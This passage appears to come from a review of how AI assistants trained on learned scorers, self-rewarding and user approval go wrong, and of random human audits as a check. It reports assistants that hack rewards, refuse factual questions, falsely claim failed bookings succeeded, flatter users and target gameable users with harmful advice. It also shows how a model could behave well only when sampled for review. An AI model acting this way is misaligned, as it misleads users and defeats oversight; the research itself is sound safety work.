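Between 41% and 66% of the scorer's gain was therefore not matched by gold reward. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the penalty for moving far from the starting assistant. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without such a penalty, and found that adding one had much the same effect as stopping early.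 A plateau fits that finding, since the penalty keeps the assistant near the point where gold reward peaks.

An average score can stay flat while something important gets much worse. The Llama assistant trained with the Llama scorer ended with a higher gold reward than it started with, but the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. Instead of answering, it typically explained how to look up the answer. A bank that monitored only an overall quality score could miss this decline.

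The two scorers were equally accurate but rewarded different things. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen scorer rated invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty, while the Llama scorer gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Both assistants already invented details in most cases, so training with the Qwen scorer mainly removed the few honest answers. Training with the Llama scorer changed behaviour much more, greatly reducing invention but causing the assistant to refuse to answer. Neither scorer gave extra reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and the assistants' tendency to do so barely changed.

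Style accounted for some of the rest. The researchers had a program strip formatting such as headings and bullet points from the answers, then scored them again. Formatting explained 35% of the unsupported reward for the Qwen assistant with the Qwen scorer, but at most 4% with the Llama scorer. With the Llama scorer, the Qwen assistant's average answer grew from 218 tokens to 847. Larger models show signs of the same tendency. In three published series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained them on preferences.

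Wang, Du and colleagues found no extra exploitation when an assistant was trained against a scorer from its own family, although the two could share blind spots. Scorers rated answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high relative to gold reward, even before any optimisation. But after equal amounts of reinforcement learning, the capture index was almost the same for matching and different families (a difference of 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.100 to 0.101). The amount of data used to train the scorer mattered much more. When the assistant wrote 64 answers and the software kept the top-scoring one, the average index was 0.42 for scorers trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

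A same-family scorer could therefore mislead a bank that is comparing assistants from different companies, but switching to a scorer from another family would probably not reduce overoptimisation much. The result applies only to shared pretraining, because every scorer was trained on answers from all the families in equal shares. A bank's scorer might have been trained only on answers from the bank's own assistant.

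All the assistants and scorers had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The gold reward is also a model, so if it shares a flaw with the scorer, the capture index counts that flaw as quality and comes out too low. Judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs, which is reassuring but does not replace human judgement. The researchers also tried replacing the score with the gold reward on a random share of training exchanges, which lowered the index.

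### Letting the assistant score itself

A fixed scorer falls behind as the assistant changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave both jobs to one model, hoping that its scoring would improve along with its answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. A model wrote the evaluations, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. The result was version 1. Each round of training then had five steps:

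1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The assistant writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same assistant scores every answer from 0 to 5 according to written instructions. It does this three times, and the software takes the average.
4. The software pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and drops the pair if they tie.
5. DPO makes the assistant more likely to write the winning answers and less likely to write the losing ones.

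The new version writes and scores the answers in the next round. No new human judgements enter after version 1.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The assistant became better at answering and slightly better at predicting human rankings. Its agreement with those rankings rose by 3 points without new human data, but the original evaluation examples had added far more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. A GPT-4 model decided the win rates and may have favoured the longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which version had written each one, and the later versions again did better.

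During each round, the researchers also used an outside judge, Claude 2, a model from another company, to compare successive versions of the assistant so that they could stop at a good point. They ran only two rounds of self-scoring and expected the gains to level off eventually. They left open whether the assistant could learn to exploit its own scoring.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a reason for the gains to level off. They ran the method for four rounds on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the winning and losing answers. The gap between them shrank to about a ninth of its original size. As the assistant improves, its worst answers improve too, and all its answers become more alike. DPO depends on the contrast between them:

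size of update ∝ w × |push towards the winning answer − push towards the losing answer|

Each push is the change to the model that would make that answer more probable, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. When the answers are nearly identical, the pushes are too, so the difference between them is close to zero. If the bank assistant promises in all four replies that the card will arrive tomorrow, changing only the wording slightly, it can't learn from any pair of them to check the courier's record.

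The researchers' remedy takes losing answers from the original model whenever those score lower, and some winning answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead. Two rounds of this used about as much computing as four ordinary rounds and produced a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.69% for the ordinary method. The remedy restores the strength of the signal but does not check its accuracy. If an assistant overrates warm promises, a stronger signal may just make it learn to offer them sooner.

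### What the guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can be stable. In their version, an answer's reward is the log-probability that the assistant itself gives to it. They call a prompt a failure if, after T rounds, the assistant gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that

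share of failures ≤ 1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the starting model gives to its most likely answer. The constant c is the lowest probability the model gives to its most likely answer for any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal result of the training.

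With 10,000 examples per round and c at 0.01, the term for the starting model shrinks by a factor of 3.3 every round. The formula only weakly supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repetition overcomes a poor start. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the one that stays, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. Long answers also make c tiny. A 100-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 0.00003.

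The theorem does not involve human judgement. Suppose the bank's assistant gives the false promise 60% of the time and the accurate reply 40% of the time, and each round squares the odds between them. The share of false promises rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The assistant has become confident and consistent, which is all the theorem requires. The proof also does not cover Yuan and colleagues' method, where the assistant scores answers by following written instructions and can give a low score to an answer it was likely to write.

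### When agreement stops tracking the truth

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's essay scores with human scores. GPT-3.5 rewrote 23 college application essays five times each, using comments and scores from a second copy of itself, with no change to its weights. The researchers hired 23 annotators who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and three of them graded each essay with the same scoring guide. The model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

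A third copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones, so a lenient judge does not explain the gap. The gap appeared when the writer and the judge could see the same earlier drafts and comments, and it widened when they shared three rounds of these instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4. The study is small and the models are old, but it suggests that the bank could reduce the risk by scoring replies with a copy of the model that sees only what a human reviewer would see.

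In mathematics, researchers can check a model's self-scoring against the correct answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each problem 32 times. An answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If 20 attempts give the answer 12 and the other 12 attempts give the answer 15, the 20 attempts earn the reward even when 15 is correct. The method works as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

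At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched training on the correct answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy reached 75% of the final level from training with correct answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to make its answers agree perfectly by writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward and its distance from the original model both jumped as its accuracy fell, so a sudden rise in the score can be a sign that accuracy is falling.

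Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to show when to stop training. Using fixed majority answers from the original model kept training stable, with similar accuracy. Using only the easiest third of the problems postponed the collapse beyond the end of the experiment, which went through them three times.

A fixed source of labels helped here because updates to the majority answers brought in only the model's own changed opinions. The frozen user predictor did so much harm in the cinema-ticket experiments because, without updates, it took in no new conversations with users outside the model.

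The evidence that self-training helps is strong for short runs. A model can often recognise a better answer than it usually writes, or find one by voting, and training makes the better answer more common. But as the model's usual answers approach the ones it would choose, further training raises the score less by improving the answers and more by exploiting errors in the score. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds and used an outside model to monitor the results, and Shafayat and colleagues would have reported an almost complete success if they had stopped after 400 steps. The failures are therefore better evidence than the successes of what a long, unattended loop would do, at least when the scorer changes along with the assistant.

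### Training on generated text over generations

A training loop can also drift away from human responses without any scorer, if each model learns to imitate text that the previous one wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described the resulting decline, which researchers call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the worst case, total collapse, as a model retaining no information about the original data.

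Rare behaviour is easy to lose. If 1% of the bank's customers threaten to close their accounts, a random sample of 100 messages has a 37% chance of containing no such threat. A user predictor trained on a sample without one would not learn to write such threats, and neither would any later predictor trained only on its output. Ordinary variety also shrinks. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that a bell curve loses all its spread if each generation estimates it from the previous generation's samples. If each generation copies the spread of 100 samples from the last, the variance falls by an average of 1% per generation, leaving about 5% after 300 generations.

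Much depends on whether the developer keeps the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models predicted the original kind of story less well. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or better. Models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of text alone does not explain the difference.

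A simplified mathematical model shows why. Let the first generation's error be 1. If new data replace old, each generation adds another 1, which makes 10 after ten generations. If the data accumulate, only 1/i of the training set is new in generation i. The new noise then moves the fitted model 1/i as far, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i². The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65. With ever-larger sets of purely generated data, generation i adds 1/i instead. That total is only 2.9 after ten generations, but it has no upper limit.

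The language models had at most 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a similar experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites other work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persists even when models are trained on a mixture of real and generated data.

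The dispute is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided collapse if its error stays below some limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that such a model can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. Researchers disagree less about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when all the data are generated, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented it.

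These findings may not carry over fully to an assistant trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards for its answers instead of imitating all of them. Shafayat and colleagues consider this an open question. But a user predictor usually learns by imitation, so the bank should not retrain it only on simulated conversations. Adding each week's real messages would keep rare complaints in the data but would do much less to correct the scorer.

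## Learning from users' approval and learning to please them

A scorer could predict people's approval perfectly and still make an assistant worse, because people approve of things that do not serve them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured the effects of sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, in an experiment with hypothetical conflicts. Sycophancy raised participants' ratings of the answer by 0.63 points and their likelihood of using the assistant again by 0.82. It also made them more convinced that they were in the right (by 2.08 points) and less likely to try to repair the damage (by 1.34).

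### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Meta's model for predicting heart reactions was poor at recognising factual answers but very good at predicting hearts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the model's scores for ten versions of a chatbot and the hearts users gave those versions.

The researchers then trained three assistants that differed only in the weight the reward gave to predicted hearts: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each assistant, the one with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more, so the prediction was right about what users would like. But scores from a separate helpfulness model fell by 4% and 16%. Both heart-trained assistants asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing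 "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and one of the two assistants answered a greeting with a farewell. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so the assistants had learned to end chats.

Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The change in tone affected far more conversations than the ones that received those extra hearts.

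### Finding the users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce more serious harm. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each batch of 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten rated highest as thumbs-up and the ten rated lowest as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

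| Task | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a problem such as gambling | Support for what the user wanted to do | To encourage it, in one case with advice on stealing medicine to sell |
| Making a booking with a tool that always failed | A booking that seemed to have worked | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advising on a risky activity the user had not tried | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
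| Answering political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The booking task closely resembles the bank's false promise, since the user could not see the tool's error message.

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The researchers then made most users in the first task reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while treating the others properly. It could tell the two groups apart because its notes on each user included character traits, such as being easily convinced by the chatbot.

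A hypothetical example shows how targeting gameable users can raise an assistant's ratings. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. If the assistant cannot tell users apart, encouragement gets the higher average rating only when more than about 55% of users are gameable. If 2% are gameable, the assistant gets higher ratings by being cautious with everyone. But among users who show a clue that makes them 80% likely to be gameable, encouragement gets an average rating of 7.6 and caution only 4.8.

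The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned that users who liked red were gameable. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation and often made mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

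Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harm only a little. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the damage. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant's scores on these tests were no different from the original model's, and adding safety examples improved the scores of assistants that were still harmful.

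The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But no real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. They also acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that never works. The experiment is strong evidence that training on users' approval will teach an assistant to give bad advice to users who reward it, if such users exist and the assistant can recognise them, but it does not show how many real users are like that.

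### Repeating the experiment with other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four tasks, leaving out bookings, with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The training compared five replies to the same prompt, so it could reinforce a harmful reply only if the assistant was already reasonably likely to write one. Williams and colleagues had chosen the extremes from a much larger batch, where a rare harmful reply had a better chance of being selected.

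Harmful targeting appeared again, but its relationship to model size depended on the task. Larger models exploited gameable users less when users discussed personal problems (the rank correlation with size was −0.84), but more when users asked about trying something risky (0.81) or about politics (0.72).

The first two tasks are similar, so the researchers changed the second task one step at a time to find out what reversed the pattern. In the personal-problems task, the instructions cast the assistant as a therapist and described the vulnerable users as vulnerable. In the risky-activity task, the assistant could infer vulnerability only from the user's writing style, such as how strongly a message sought validation. After the researchers added the therapist role and the descriptions and removed the differences in style, the pattern came close to that of the first task. Larger models seem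 to be better at heeding an explicit warning, but also at noticing and exploiting a faint clue.

Safety training explained the protection in the personal-problems task better than size did. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models. Existing safety tests poorly predicted which models would go wrong. The most useful of the seven, a sycophancy test, worked well only for the risky-activity task.

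In both advice tasks, simulated users also gave higher ratings to replies that asked them a question, so a developer might get some of the benefits of user feedback without the harm. However, this study also had no real users, and its largest models were far smaller than the leading ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

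The update made several changes, including to how memory and fresher data were used. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believed the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

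OpenAI did not say that the thumbs signal alone had caused the problem, and it published no comparison with a version trained without the signal. It said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It did not explain how it turned clicks into a reward. The reward was presumably a prediction, because reinforcement learning scores newly written answers that no user has rated yet.

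Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned with tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the expert testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

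The user trial could not show whether the model helped people or only pleased them. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a model trained partly on such ratings would tend to do well on these measures either way. The testers' unease was evidence that depended less on those ratings.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to treating problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the user trial looks good and testers' impressions are the only evidence of a problem. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try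 a model before launch.

### Training on real users' replies

Unlike predicted replies, real ones contain no errors about how people write or when they complain, and they stay current as the assistant changes. But one direct comparison suggests that the difference in results can be small. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test of a video recommender in which training with a reward model increased watch time by 0.54%, while training on users' actual behaviour increased it by 0.61%. Watch time is a weak measure of whether people were glad they watched.

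The choice of signal can matter more. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, a public chatbot, to train models to predict features of the user's next message, such as its length or mood. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and software chose the one with the best predicted score. The models had learned from real people's reactions, but nobody had reacted to the new replies when they were scored.

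In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost, according to crowdworkers.

| Reaction the software aimed for | Lead over original chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
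| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Optimizing the chatbot to get any reply made it more controversial, perhaps because provoked users write back. Optimizing it for users' joy halved the share of its messages that were controversial. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 200 chatbot messages. If the samples were that small, chance could explain the rise in unfriendliness but probably not the effect of optimizing for joy. Pang and colleagues also note that avoiding controversy could prevent serious discussion. If the bank counted another message from the customer as a success, it would reward its assistant for leaving problems unsolved.

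Complaints may be a better source of training data than praise because they are more common and more specific. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% of users as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. (The name is unrelated to drift as defined earlier.) For each complaint, the assistant reads the conversation and writes a new answer to the same request. DPO then trains the assistant to favour the new answer over the one that drew the complaint. Because the rejected answer comes from an old conversation, this avoids a weakness of self-rewarding, in which the two answers become nearly identical as the assistant improves.

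An assistant with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench after two rounds. In a longer run, it reached 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while two competing methods declined after the first round. Tests found no increase in toxic output and no loss of resistance to harmful requests.

It is less clear that the users' dissatisfaction caused the improvement. When the researchers repeated the training with answers judged by GPT-4 instead of users, the 7-billion-parameter assistant gained 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 from users' complaints, and a larger one gained 4.2, compared with 3.3. Much of the benefit may come from contrasting a fresh answer with a poor one from another model. Nobody checked whether the fresh answer would have satisfied the user.

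*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs neither labels nor a second answer. The assistant's original answer stays the same, but the software calculates how probable each of its tokens would have been if the assistant had already seen the user's next message:

credit for a token = log p(token, given the conversation and the next message) − log p(token, given the conversation)

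Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.05, that token's credit is −2.5, and training makes it less likely in similar situations. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its credit is +0.2. An unrelated next message hardly changes the probabilities, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it.

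The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. The model improved on all five of their main benchmarks, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. With randomly selected conversations, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was about half as large, and performance on difficult mathematics and programming prompts fell slightly. Training on the recorded answers as examples to imitate did much worse in a test with a smaller model, cutting its AlpacaEval 2 result from 37.9% to 18.9%. The gains from feedback are modest but useful, and they come from data that companies already have, although no real users compared the assistants before and after training.

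Training on real replies does not solve the problem of the bank's false promise, because the customer's immediate thank-you is genuine. Her complaint may come a week later in a new conversation, and a method that learns only from the next message would not connect it to the promise.

### When preferences change

Users' preferences can change, and the assistant may cause the change. Suppose a new customer would rate a careful explanation 4 and a quick reassurance 3. After months of quick reassurance, she would rate the explanation 2 and the reassurance 5. Training that maximises the sum of her ratings over a long enough period would favour reassurance, because its total would eventually exceed the total for explanations. By her original preferences, however, she would be getting answers she rates 3 instead of answers she rates 4.

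*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a mathematical framework for such cases, in which a person's preferences can change and the AI system can influence them. It compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each either risks encouraging influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious, so there may be no simple way to decide which of the customer's preferences should count.

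The period over which training counts a customer's reactions also matters. If only her next reaction counts, the assistant gains by pleasing her now but not by making her easier to please later. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Counting later reactions would let a customer's regret count against a bad answer, but it would also reward the assistant for shaping what she likes. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but they suspected that their training method was too unstable at that length to give a proper test.

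An assistant that learns quickly from replies can adapt when a user's preferences change, whatever the cause. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a simulated user's preferences switched to the opposite after 250 interactions, and the assistant soon reversed what it had learned. This is useful if a customer who liked short answers now needs detailed ones, but the researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the assistant towards unsafe behaviour. The method would also adapt to a preference that the assistant itself had created.

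Retraining the bank's user predictor on recent messages has a similar limitation. If customers have come to expect instant reassurance, the updated predictor will predict their responses more accurately, and the scorer will then treat that expectation as what customers want.

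## Random human checks inside the loop

If a scorer treats whatever pleases customers as good for them, correcting it requires judgements from people who know more than the customers do. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, proposed a method called counterfactual oversight that needs very few of these judgements.

### How counterfactual oversight works

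Each decision goes through the same steps:

1. The predictor estimates the judgement that a person would give if consulted.
2. The system acts on that estimate.
3. Software flips a biased coin, whose result the system can neither see nor predict. It lands heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
4. If it lands heads, a person receives the decision with its context and gives a real judgement. If it lands tails, nobody looks.
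5. The predictor trains on the real judgements.

Suppose the bank's assistant has drafted both the accurate reply about the missing card and the false promise. The predictor estimates that a reviewer with the courier's record would give the accurate reply a 4 and the promise a 1, so the assistant sends the accurate reply. The coin then lands tails, as it nearly always does. The decision therefore rests on a counterfactual judgement, the one a reviewer would have given if the coin had landed heads.

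The customer never waits for the reviewer, even when their case is randomly selected for review. The reviewer can therefore spend an hour on one case or ask a colleague, and the predictor learns to predict careful judgements instead of hurried ones. If the system still makes a bad decision, either the predictor was wrong about what the reviewer would say or the reviewer would have made the same mistake. Improving the predictor reduces only the first kind of error.

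There are two reasons to keep some chance of a human check. Reviewers who never review anything forget how, and the predictor needs examples of human judgments. Christiano expected a capable predictor to need few examples because it could learn about people from other sources. For instance, if someone asks movers to be careful with some boxes, it could infer that the person would probably object to a plan that involves dropping them. But the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Collecting that many at ten checks a day would take over six months.

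### Why the checked decisions are typical

A predictor trained on a fixed set of examples can go wrong later, either because the work changes or because the predictor relied on a pattern that held only in those examples. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that labelling a random sample of live decisions and continuing to train on them addresses both problems.

Replies must be selected for human checking at random, independently of what the assistant decides. Then, if reviewers would reject 4% of all the assistant's replies, the expected rejection rate is 4% for both the replies they check and the ones they don't. Good behaviour on the checked replies is therefore evidence of good behaviour on the rest, although the two groups can differ by chance.

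Suppose instead that the bank's reviewers only look at conversations from weekday mornings. Training corrects the habits that reviewers see, so the assistant could become careful in the morning and stay careless in the evening, without any intention to deceive. It could also learn to rely on much less obvious clues than the time of day. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to treat users differently according to their favourite colour. If a hidden coin flip decides which conversations are reviewed, the assistant has no such clue to learn. Christiano doubts that developers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to make this choice, but regards it as an easy solution for extreme cases.

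The reviewer's judgement must also be independent of the prediction. Wei Dai lists this as a separate condition in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which applies the same idea to systems that answer questions by making predictions. If a reviewer sees that the predictor gave a reply 5 out of 5, she may lean towards a 5, and training would then reward the predictor for influencing her. The bank's reviewers have to see the reply, but the software should hide the predicted score.

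This independence is harder to achieve when predictions affect what they predict. If investors trust a forecast that a share price will fall, they sell, and the price falls. Hiding the forecast whenever the coin selects it for training prevents this, so the predictor trains only on outcomes it did not cause. But a comment on Dai's post raises the case of several groups running such predictors with separate coins. When one group hides its forecast, the others' forecasts may still reach the market, so each predictor could train on outcomes the others influenced.

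Dai also lists problems that random selection does not solve. The predictor may do badly while it adjusts to a change, an imperfect imitation of a person may not share that person's values, and training may produce a model that pursues something other than accurate prediction.

### What the average guarantee covers

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. A system can then make mistakes, learn from them and still do well overall. In *Low stakes alignment*, he compares it with a system that always does what its overseers would want, and sets this target:

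total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, and k is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from the latest data. The bank example is simplest if a whole week counts as one decision. If the bank retrains every week, k is 1 and ρ is the loss in the worst possible week. With a constant of 1, the total loss over 52 weeks would be at most about 7 of those worst weeks, or 14% of the maximum possible loss. Over four years it would be at most about 14 worst weeks, or 7% of the maximum, so the average weekly loss falls even as the total grows.

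Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for simple models. Christiano expects similar limits for neural networks but has only informal arguments. The formula also assumes that the training signal measures the value of each decision correctly, but the bank's reviewers score only a sample.

*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) considers a system that repeatedly chooses among the recommendations of several experts and can check only n of the outcomes. However it picks which outcomes to check, there is some sequence of events for which its average loss exceeds that of always following the best expert by an amount at least proportional to 1/√n. Halving this worst-case excess takes four times as many checks. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, so checking a tiny fraction of them can be enough for average quality if the system makes enough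 decisions.

A guarantee about small losses also does not protect against problems reviewers cannot recognise. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

### Rare faults and disasters

If a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and consults a person on 0.001% of them, reviewers see ten decisions a day. A fault in 1 of every 10,000 decisions occurs 100 times a day, but reviewers see it about once in 1,000 days.

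| How common the fault is | Occurrences per day | Average wait until a reviewer sees one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 decisions | 10,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 days (274 years) |

In every row, the fault occurs about 100,000 times before anyone sees it, because the average number of occurrences up to the first sighting is 1 divided by the audit rate, regardless of how common the fault is. At the bank's audit rate of 0.2%, that average is 500. The larger system would have to check 1% of its decisions, or 10,000 a day, to see the 1-in-10,000 fault once a day.

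Whether 500 or 100,000 occurrences are tolerable depends on the fault. The bank can probably tolerate misspelled street names. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once. For such events, an average is the wrong measure. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreparable harm, 99.9999% of decisions are safe, but a system that makes a million decisions a day has only a 37% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that day.

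Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem mathematically, using a system that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The system's performance is the product of its chances of avoiding disaster at each step, so good decisions at other steps cannot make up for one terrible decision. They proved that, in the worst case, a system is almost certain to cause a disaster if the share of steps at which it asks for help falls towards zero, even if the mentor could always have prevented it.

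The result is better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions. The second condition is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where μ is the chance of avoiding disaster, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a fixed number. If L is 0.01 and two situations are 0.1 apart, using the mentor's advice for one of them in the other adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, and the share of decisions that need the mentor approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar rule: the system acts alone if the situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

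Unlike with the hidden coin, the system asks because a case is unfamiliar, and it asks before acting. If the bank's assistant could close accounts or make large transfers, a random check the next day would be too late for the affected customer, so those actions would need approval in advance.

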